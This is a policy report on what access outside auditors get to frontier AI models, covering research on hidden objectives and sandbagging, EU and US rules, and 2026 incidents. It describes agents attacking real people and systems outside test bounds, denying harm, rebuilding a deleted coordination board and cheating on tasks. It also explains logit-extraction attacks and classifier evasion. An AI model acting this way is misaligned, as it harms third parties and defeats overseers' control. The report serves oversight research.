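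Auditors need more than a chat window, because a customer using one cannot start the model's reply, make the model write the user's message or strip away the chat format. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also class such methods as black-box, but acknowledge that continuing a partly written user message is a non-standard form of access. They trained models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. When the auditor started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or had the model finish a user's message, the auditor discovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. Methods based on activations also helped, but less, perhaps because a model that refuses to answer needn't draw on its secret.

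AuditBench is therefore evidence for access between a chat window and the weights, whatever the tools are called. But access alone added nothing, since the same three sampling methods helped only when a second model ran them for the agent. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded tools also gave the agent many more replies to read, so part of their advantage may come from extra queries and computing rather than the method. The gains came mostly on models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

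### Audits by teams of people

Deeper access seems to have helped in an earlier experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to game the scores used in its training, then gave it to four teams to audit. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had only the API, did not.

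Access to training data may explain why the two results differ. The successful teams received training data together with model weights, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools included training data, and an auditor who can search the examples a model learned from may not need to study its activations. Only one team was limited to the API, and it may also have been unlucky or less skilled. The experiment is a good reason to give auditors more than an API, but it provides no evidence about log-probabilities or versions without safeguards.

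In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI and its partners, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A second team had to identify those two without flagging the other three. It could read and rewrite every system prompt from the start.

| What the auditors used | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transcripts and changes to the system prompt | They missed the model that underperformed on nearly everything and suspected all three honest ones |
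| Hidden activations | Detectors correctly pointed to that model, but also reacted to harmless habits, and the team did not trust them |
| Training the models not to refuse | Refusals almost disappeared, but no model's scores improved |
| Training the models on one correct answer to a test | The team caught the model it had missed, though some honest models improved too |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly without permission to train them, and two with permission and 80 more hours of work. The extra time may explain part of the improvement.

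The failed attempt with refusals matters for helpful-only models because removing a model's refusals may not stop it from giving wrong answers on purpose. If it doesn't, a misuse evaluation would understate what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues note that training against refusals had worked in earlier studies, which often used training examples closer to the tests, but their own result shows that auditors can't count on this training to work.

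Log-probabilities might not have helped either. The model that the auditors missed had been trained to copy a weaker model's full probability distributions, not just its words. Its log-probabilities would presumably have looked much like the weaker model's, though nobody tested this. A model that underperformed without such training might be easier to catch, as the simpler models in a practice round were.

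### How far the results carry over

Nearly all of these experiments use faults that researchers planted. This lets them check the auditor's answer, but it can make the task easier or harder than a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise gradually. The saboteurs in the sandbagging game, however, trained their models specifically to fool auditors, which ordinary training would not do.

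Training can also fail to make a model show its planted behaviour reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the comparison model. AuditBench's main results use the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama did. However, a weak behaviour would still make an audit look like a failure when there was little to find.

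Other behaviours are so narrow that ordinary methods never trigger them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five text-only methods never detected a planted loyalty, although some of the auditors knew the conditions under which it appeared. Detection rose modestly after the auditors learned whom the model favoured. The experiment changed what the auditors knew but not their access to the model, so it suggests that information about a model can help auditors in ways that more queries cannot.

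The results also may not carry over to today's leading models. All the main experiments use small classifiers or open models of up to about 120 billion parameters, and most of these models answer without the long reasoning that leading models use. Eight numbers that summarise a two-sentence answer may not adequately describe a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, and a model that recognises tests may hide a behaviour that the tested models would show. The detectors were small too. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve at each level of access, because a better method might extract more from the same information. This applies especially to log-probabilities, which they reduced to a handful of averages and extremes.

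### The missing comparison

Of these studies, only the one by Goyal and colleagues measures log-probabilities separately from both text and hidden layers. AuditBench never gives its agent log-probabilities. In both AuditBench and the sandbagging game, the auditors could change the system prompt from the beginning, so neither shows how much that ability helps. No study here gives one group of auditors a released model and another group its helpful-only version, then compares how many hidden behaviours they find. The gains described earlier in this report, such as narrower error bars from log-probabilities and higher misuse scores from helpful-only models, are improvements in particular measurements and don't show that an auditor with this access reaches the right conclusion about a model more often.

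A direct test would use the same models, auditors, hours and number of queries in every condition. In one condition, auditors would have only text. Others would add log-probabilities, control of the system prompt, or a helpful-only version, first one at a time and then all together. In the last condition, auditors would have the weights. Some of the models should have nothing wrong with them, as in the sandbagging game, so researchers can count false accusations as well as successes.

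If auditors succeeded 35 per cent of the time with text alone and 45 per cent with log-probabilities, a test comparing the two would need about 370 independent audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Teams of people could never do that many, but automated auditors could. AuditBench already included 896 runs with each set of tools, although these were not fully independent because each model was audited 16 times.

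Researchers could run the first part of this test without a developer's permission, because AuditBench's models and agent are public. Anyone who runs the models can read their log-probabilities, so a researcher could give the agent access to these as a fourteenth set of tools. Helpful-only versions are harder to test, because training a model not to refuse might also weaken the behaviour the auditors are meant to find. For the leading closed models, a developer would have to plant the behaviours itself, prepare each version and give outside auditors access without telling them what to look for.

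## Who receives this access, and what do the rules require?

In most cases, the developer chooses which outsiders may test a model before release, which versions they get and how long they have. The main exception is the European Union, where the European Commission can order a developer to give it access, under detailed rules that took effect on 10 August 2026.

### Government testers

CAISI regularly tests models without their usual protections. NIST disclosed this in May 2026 when it announced new agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part.

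The texts of the agreements are not public, so it is hard to know what NIST meant by "reduced or removed safeguards". A company could meet that description by switching off its classifiers, supplying a helpful-only model, or doing both, and these choices can produce very different scores on the same test. It is also unknown whether CAISI receives log-probabilities or whether all five companies offer it the same terms.

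More is known about how government testers examine the safeguards themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI access to several versions of their safety classifiers. The companies also shared classifier scores, details of the safeguards' design, content policies and known weaknesses. Scores are useful because a refusal shows only that a request crossed the threshold. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.80, and a tester's rewording lowers a request's score from 0.97 to 0.83. Both versions would be refused, but the tester could see from the scores that the rewording had nearly worked.

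The public now learns little from the American tests. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. They also had CAISI take down the May announcement, which contained the remark about reduced safeguards. CAISI continued to test models internally.

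The White House has since become more involved with the unit, which became CAISSI in the autumn. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would transfer to the White House. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. The unit had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

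Some critics told AP that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring it more prominence and money. Companies might also be more willing to give sensitive model versions to a unit with White House backing. But if a tester publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether good access led to good tests.

The administration has a separate framework for reviewing models before release, and it has kept the terms secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain them on 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the reply of 30 October, in which the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Protect Democracy had also asked who the framework's "trusted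 partners" are, and the list of who may see models early is not public either.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators publish more about their access. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol:

- the final checkpoint, meaning the weights as they stood at the end of training;
- a "railfree" version, a name that suggests reduced safeguards but not which ones;
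- the model's raw chain of thought;
- a guide to setting up Codex;
- updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's risks.

Log-probabilities are not on the list, and they rarely appear in accounts of outside testing. Charnock and colleagues' example of a company providing them dates from 2023.

METR's result shows why it helps to see how a model reached its answers. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A tester who saw only which tasks the model had passed would have reported something close to the higher figure. METR did not consider either number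 a robust measurement.

METR also relied on OpenAI's statements when evaluating earlier models. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. According to METR, its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also used reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about the training pressures on the model. Such statements can cover things that no test of the model would reveal, but METR could not check them as it could check a score.

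Some access has extended beyond models about to be released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR needed this access because it was studying whether agents used inside the companies could escape control, and those agents may run on models that are never released to the public.

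### How long testers get

Time is often the tightest limit. Under the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The table compares this with testing periods from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The last column converts each period into weekdays.

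| Tester | Model | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days | About 5 |
| METR | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 weeks | 15 |
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Access began 7 days before launch | 5 at most |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 weeks | 10 |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days | 6 |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days | 3 |
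| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Less than the 12 days before launch | 8 at most |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8 days | 6 |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5. METR first received a version on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release, but spent only three weeks on the evaluation. The table leaves out the many tests whose duration nobody disclosed, so the tests it lists may not be typical.

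A short access period can prevent an auditor from giving a formal assessment. Apollo gave none for Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by miclchen.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities let a tester reach a given precision with fewer samples. But most forms of access take time to use. A tester with three working days can run existing question sets on a helpful-only model, but would struggle to design a new test, discover a bug in it and run it again.

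### Who controls the report

Developers can also influence what testers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says there was an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. It could also publish anything that relied only on public information. However, OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

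The terms were stricter when METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets them out:

- **Time on site.** Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.
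- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions.
- **Evidence.** They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.
- **Money.** METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained over 100.

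Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation.

The investigators could not query the internal model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the investigators could read the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack but could not test them. Many of the agents, for example, had been given impossible tasks by mistake. With access, the investigators could have run the model in the same setting with solvable tasks and counted how often it still tried to cheat.

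METR has since asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

METR also acknowledges that voluntary access creates pressure. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. AP points out more generally that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

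### Access for approved customers

Organisations can also apply for access to a model with fewer safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic released version 5.2 of its paired models, Fable and Mythos, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the one with fewer safeguards.

This helps a hospital's security team whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifiers. For an auditor, Mythos only partly replaces testing access because, like Mythos 5.1, it presumably still refuses many harmful requests. An auditor who needs a model that does not refuse still has to ask for a helpful-only model.

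### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a part of the code of practice that developers can choose to sign, offers one way to meet those obligations. The chapter's drafters expected the obligations to apply to between 5 and 15 developers.

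Appendix 3.4 of the code describes what a developer that has signed should give the teams that evaluate its models:

- adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, and chains of thought;
- the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists";
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, again as appropriate;
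- enough time, with 20 business days as an example;
- enough computing power and engineering help, including help to find refusals that artificially lower a model's scores.

Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. A developer does not need them if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. Nor does it need them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. To meet this second condition, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk.

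These qualifications leave the developer a lot of discretion. It could argue that a particular test doesn't need logits, which would be a weak argument for a multiple-choice biology test but a strong one for a long hacking exercise. A developer that has never made a helpful-only model has none to share, but it would still have to satisfy Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are concerned about. That would be very hard with a model that refused most of the questions.

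The code is more definite about the period after release. Under Measure 3.5, developers give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. The measure does not mention logits, so an evaluator has a clearer claim to a helpful-only model than to log-probabilities. If a signatory in Anthropic's position had a helpful-only version of Mythos, offering Mythos alone would not meet this commitment.

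Under Measure 3.5, developers also may not retaliate against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release, so terms like those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol would not obviously conflict with it.

Signatories must also report to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on the access they gave their own teams and outsiders. The office can therefore compare developers in a way the public cannot.

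### How much access is "appropriate"?

The code does not specify how much access a given test requires. It says "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, to these standards in that order. On their reading, helpful-only models and 20 business days are the minimum for external evaluators, while log-probabilities are part of the state of the art.

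The case for making helpful-only models part of the minimum rests on Measure 3.5, which already requires developers to provide versions with few safeguards after release. Providing them before release should cost about the same and carry similar security risks, so the argument is that it is also proportionate to provide them for the main evaluation. This is persuasive on cost, but a developer could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret, or that the drafters would have used the same wording in both places if they had wanted the same rule.

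The three standards also depend partly on what companies already do. Charnock and colleagues place log-probabilities in AL2 because a developer has offered them before. If developers stopped offering them, as several have done for ordinary customers, log-probabilities could seem less like the state of the art by the same reasoning, even though they would be just as useful to testers. The 20-day minimum, by contrast, is supposed to be best practice, but few documented tests come near it.

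Charnock and colleagues accept that the code is open to interpretation and that their levels rely on public information about what companies provide. Even meeting best practice might not be enough to comply. Developers could still use the levels to make their reports comparable. If a developer reported "We gave the evaluator AL1 access for 12 business days" instead of "we gave adequate access", a regulator could check the claim against a list.

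### What the Commission can order

The Commission does not have to depend on the code, because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access from the developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. The Commission issues a decision that states what the developer must provide, how and by when. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

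Under Article 2, the access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and it may include:

- use of the model through its programming interface;
- internal access, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have;
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

Log-probabilities, system prompts and helpful-only models do not appear by name, but the reference to employees would cover them wherever the developer's staff can use them, and the list is not exhaustive. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train a helpful-only version if none existed, because the Regulation concerns access to elements of a model rather than the creation of new ones. If the Commission's experts had the weights, however, they could try to train out the refusals themselves.

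Developers must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require them to stop logging its activity where needed to keep the evaluation confidential. A developer that can see the test questions could train its next model on them or learn what the evaluator suspects. Private evaluators face the same risk, and signatories to the code promise not to store or analyse external evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission.

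Finding suitable experts may be difficult. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The experts with the most experience testing frontier models often have such contracts. METR, for instance, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it access and credits. The Regulation doesn't automatically exclude such organisations, but a developer can object to an appointment.

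These powers are much stronger than anything in the code, and the AI Act backs them with fines. But the Commission has to decide to use them for a particular model, whereas the code's commitments apply to every signatory's new models.

### American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company could hire an auditor on time and show it only documents and the public product, because the deadlines don't specify what an auditor may see.

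*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that Congress is considering. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the regulator could presumably withhold approval until it had the access it wanted.

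The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would address access more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. On-site evaluators could more easily use sensitive model versions without taking copies. But METR was on site at OpenAI and still could not query the main model, so an evaluator's access rights matter more than their location.

### Developers' objections

The main objection to wider access is security. Charnock and colleagues list several ways in which it could go wrong:

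- a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack;
- a leak of classifier weaknesses would help people who want to get round the safeguards;
- someone who tests models for several companies could carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

Log-probabilities carry a more technical risk, because they can reveal the size of a model's internal layers. A language model typically computes its logits from a much shorter list of numbers, h, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix W:

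z = W h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 8,000 numbers. The lists of 100,000 logits can then vary in only 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts a tester tries. After a little over 8,000 prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the tester can work out the length of h from when this starts. The tester needs enough of each list to detect this, so a service that returns only the top few alternatives reveals much less.

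Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the weights on their own servers, let evaluators work through an API, and apply the same controls as for confidential system prompts, such as expiring accounts and records of use. They judge that AL2, which includes log-probabilities and fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. That seems right for theft of the weights, since they never leave the company. It is less convincing for helpful-only models, because the danger comes from their answers, which an evaluator can copy.

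A developer that logs every query can catch someone planning an attack, but it can also see the whole test, which the evaluator has an interest in keeping confidential. The Commission can have logging switched off for its own evaluations, which protects confidentiality but leaves the Commission to supervise its experts. For private evaluators, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of misuse.

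Developers also object that providing access takes staff time and delays releases. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing, whoever oversees it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and follow shared standards so that they do not have to negotiate each test separately. This would save staff time but would not shorten a 20-day test.

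Measure 3.5 of the code provides for testing after release, which avoids the delay. This is reasonable for a small update to a familiar model. It is riskier for a model that may be much more dangerous than its predecessors, because the public would already be using the model when evaluators found a problem, and nobody could recall the weights if the developer had published them.

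## What can go wrong when this access is granted, and how is it contained?

In the best-documented incident of 2026, UK AISI staff used their access as agreed, but the models they were testing targeted strangers on the internet. Developers who object to wider access mostly worry instead about dishonest or careless people. Access can also harm a developer in less visible ways, because token probabilities carry information about how a model is built and thieves can steal an auditor's credentials.

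### A cyber exercise that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure what the models could do. The models were presumably not helpful-only versions, because AISI refers to their alignment training.

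In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the bounds of the test. The table combines AISI's figures with a count of runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of bounds | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

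Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run that went out of bounds also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent found a public software project and apparently took it for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code accepted into the project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. When a member of the public warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and kept trying. The maintainer refused the code. Willison describes a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers more than 34 hours.

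AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, but it says that some actions had limited real effects and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

### Would the classifiers have prevented it?

AISI names several causes. The agents could reach the whole internet, and nobody had told them what they could use it for. OpenAI (2026) notes, however, that the instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. Some faulty task prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. General security monitoring caught the agents, but it did not follow the evaluation as it ran. AISI also blames the agents' persistence, because some broke the rules even when they had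 everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI calls the missing classifiers central to the set-up but does not list them among the causes. Its report includes no comparison run with the classifiers turned on, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped the agents. They would probably have blocked much of what the agents did, since Fable 5 made no progress on one set of cybersecurity tests when its classifiers blocked flagged requests. But that would have stopped the exercise itself, including the attacks AISI wanted to see.

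A classifier is also poorly suited to keeping a hacking test within its limits. It works from the text of a request, and a request to attack a simulated server can be worded exactly like a request to attack a real one. Other steps, such as opening an account or writing a persuasive message, may not look like hacking.

The absence of classifiers also cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent under similar conditions.

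UK AISI's researchers then rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

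In July the model wrote that real people were fictional, so a similar claim during a test is not a good reason for testers to dismiss an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

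AISI staff must now justify internet access for these tests, which was previously granted by default. AISI said in August that it was adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It had also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October, AISI (2026) described the security work as extensive, but according to an update earlier that month, some of it remained to be done.

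AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published one by early December. The main investigations so far therefore come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which developed the model that took most of the actions.

### Other tests with reduced safeguards

OpenAI had also reduced its models' safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said all the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". It later used the broader phrase "reduced safeguards". Neither phrase makes clear whether the company had retrained the models to refuse less, switched off classifiers, or both.

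OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an incident that shows what can happen under conditions auditors often request, although no outside auditor was involved. It says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype. Reduced refusals may have made the agents more willing to attack, and flaws in shared infrastructure gave them a route to the internet.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents shared a lack of monitoring (*AI agents went rogue again*). His description fits the AISI case better than OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. At some point OpenAI deleted the message board its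 agents were using to coordinate, and they built another. Monitoring helps only if someone has decided in advance what will end a test and has the authority to end it.

A different fault occurred at Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for developers. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, which the company had fixed before the first public disclosure on 30 July.

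The four Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier also followed from an accidental connection. To look for others, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. This fault is easy to prevent. Before any model runs, the tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

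OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and lowered safeguards. The review also covers isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Auditors will probably face more questions and a longer wait before they receive a model with lowered safeguards.

### What token probabilities reveal about a model

A tester with full lists of logits can work out the width of a model's last internal layer. Hurel and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models. For under $20, Carlini's team recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models and learned that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048.

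They did this although the service returned only the few most likely tokens. It also had a bias setting, which let customers make chosen tokens more likely. By adding the same large bias to several obscure tokens and one reference token r, an attacker could force them all into the returned list. The bias then cancels out:

log p(i) − log p(r) = z(i) − z(r)

If the list has five entries, each request reveals four logits relative to the reference. Finding a width of 8,000 requires a table of logits for at least 8,000 tokens by 8,000 prompts, which takes about 16 million requests to fill. OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI, for example, stopped the bias setting from affecting the log-probabilities it returned.

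An auditor who receives the full distribution needs no such trick. The 8,000 or so requests required are fewer than many ordinary evaluations use, so a limit on the number of requests would not protect the secret. On the other hand, the secret is a modest one. The attack recovers the final matrix W only up to an unknown mixing of its columns, because for any invertible matrix A

W h = (W A)(A⁻¹ h)

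and the logits are the same either way. The attacker learns the width and something about the last layer, but none of the layers before it. A competitor could use the width to guess at the model's size and cost, but could not run the model.

Copying a model's behaviour is a larger commercial worry. In distillation, a company trains its own model to imitate another's outputs. With text alone, the copy q learns from whichever token y the original happened to choose, by reducing −log q(y). With probabilities it can learn from every alternative at once, by reducing

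−Σ p(i) log q(i)

In the earlier example, "bleach" had a probability of 67 per cent. One sampled word shows only that "bleach" was possible. Estimating its probability with a standard error of five points takes about 88 samples, while one request for log-probabilities gives the exact figure. Log-probabilities help most with unlikely words, which may never turn up in a sample.

Withholding probabilities makes copying a model slower but doesn't prevent it. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. This kind of distillation is possible with ordinary text outputs.

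These risks are smaller with a few vetted auditors than with the public. A developer knows who they are, can forbid them by contract to train on the outputs, and can sue. It can also return only what a particular test needs:

- For multiple-choice questions, the top few alternatives for one token are enough.
- For importance sampling, the service can return one total for each text the auditor supplies. Working out a width of 8,000 from single totals would take about 64 million requests, which a developer would notice.
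- For steering methods such as LogitTilt, the auditor needs the full distribution, so the developer has to accept that the width may leak.

Rounding is another easy precaution. If the service rounds each log-probability to two decimal places, the errors over a 200-token reply typically add up to about 0.04, which changes the reply's estimated probability by about 4 per cent. That error hardly matters when the auditor is trying to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, but the rounding also does little to hinder copying.

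### How people and credentials fail

Hurel and colleagues' Access-Risk Matrix rates the risks of each kind of access. High means an attack would be much harder without the access, medium means the access helps, and low means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for the kinds of access closest to those in this report.

| Risk | Logits | System prompts | Changing safety controls |
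|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Reconstruction of how it was made | Low | Not rated | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Low | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Medium | High |

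The matrix rates all queries and outputs together, including logits, so a developer cannot tell from it how much risk log-probabilities add to that of ordinary text. The high rating for bypassing safeguards, for example, is based partly on studying patterns of refusal, which anyone can do through a chat window.

The last column covers altering the model's internals, so it doesn't describe safeguard-free variants well. Input and output filters belong to another category, which is rated medium for bypassing safeguards and high for access that continues too long. Helpful-only models have no entry. An auditor who only sends questions to a helpful-only model cannot tamper with it, so the high rating for tampering does not apply.

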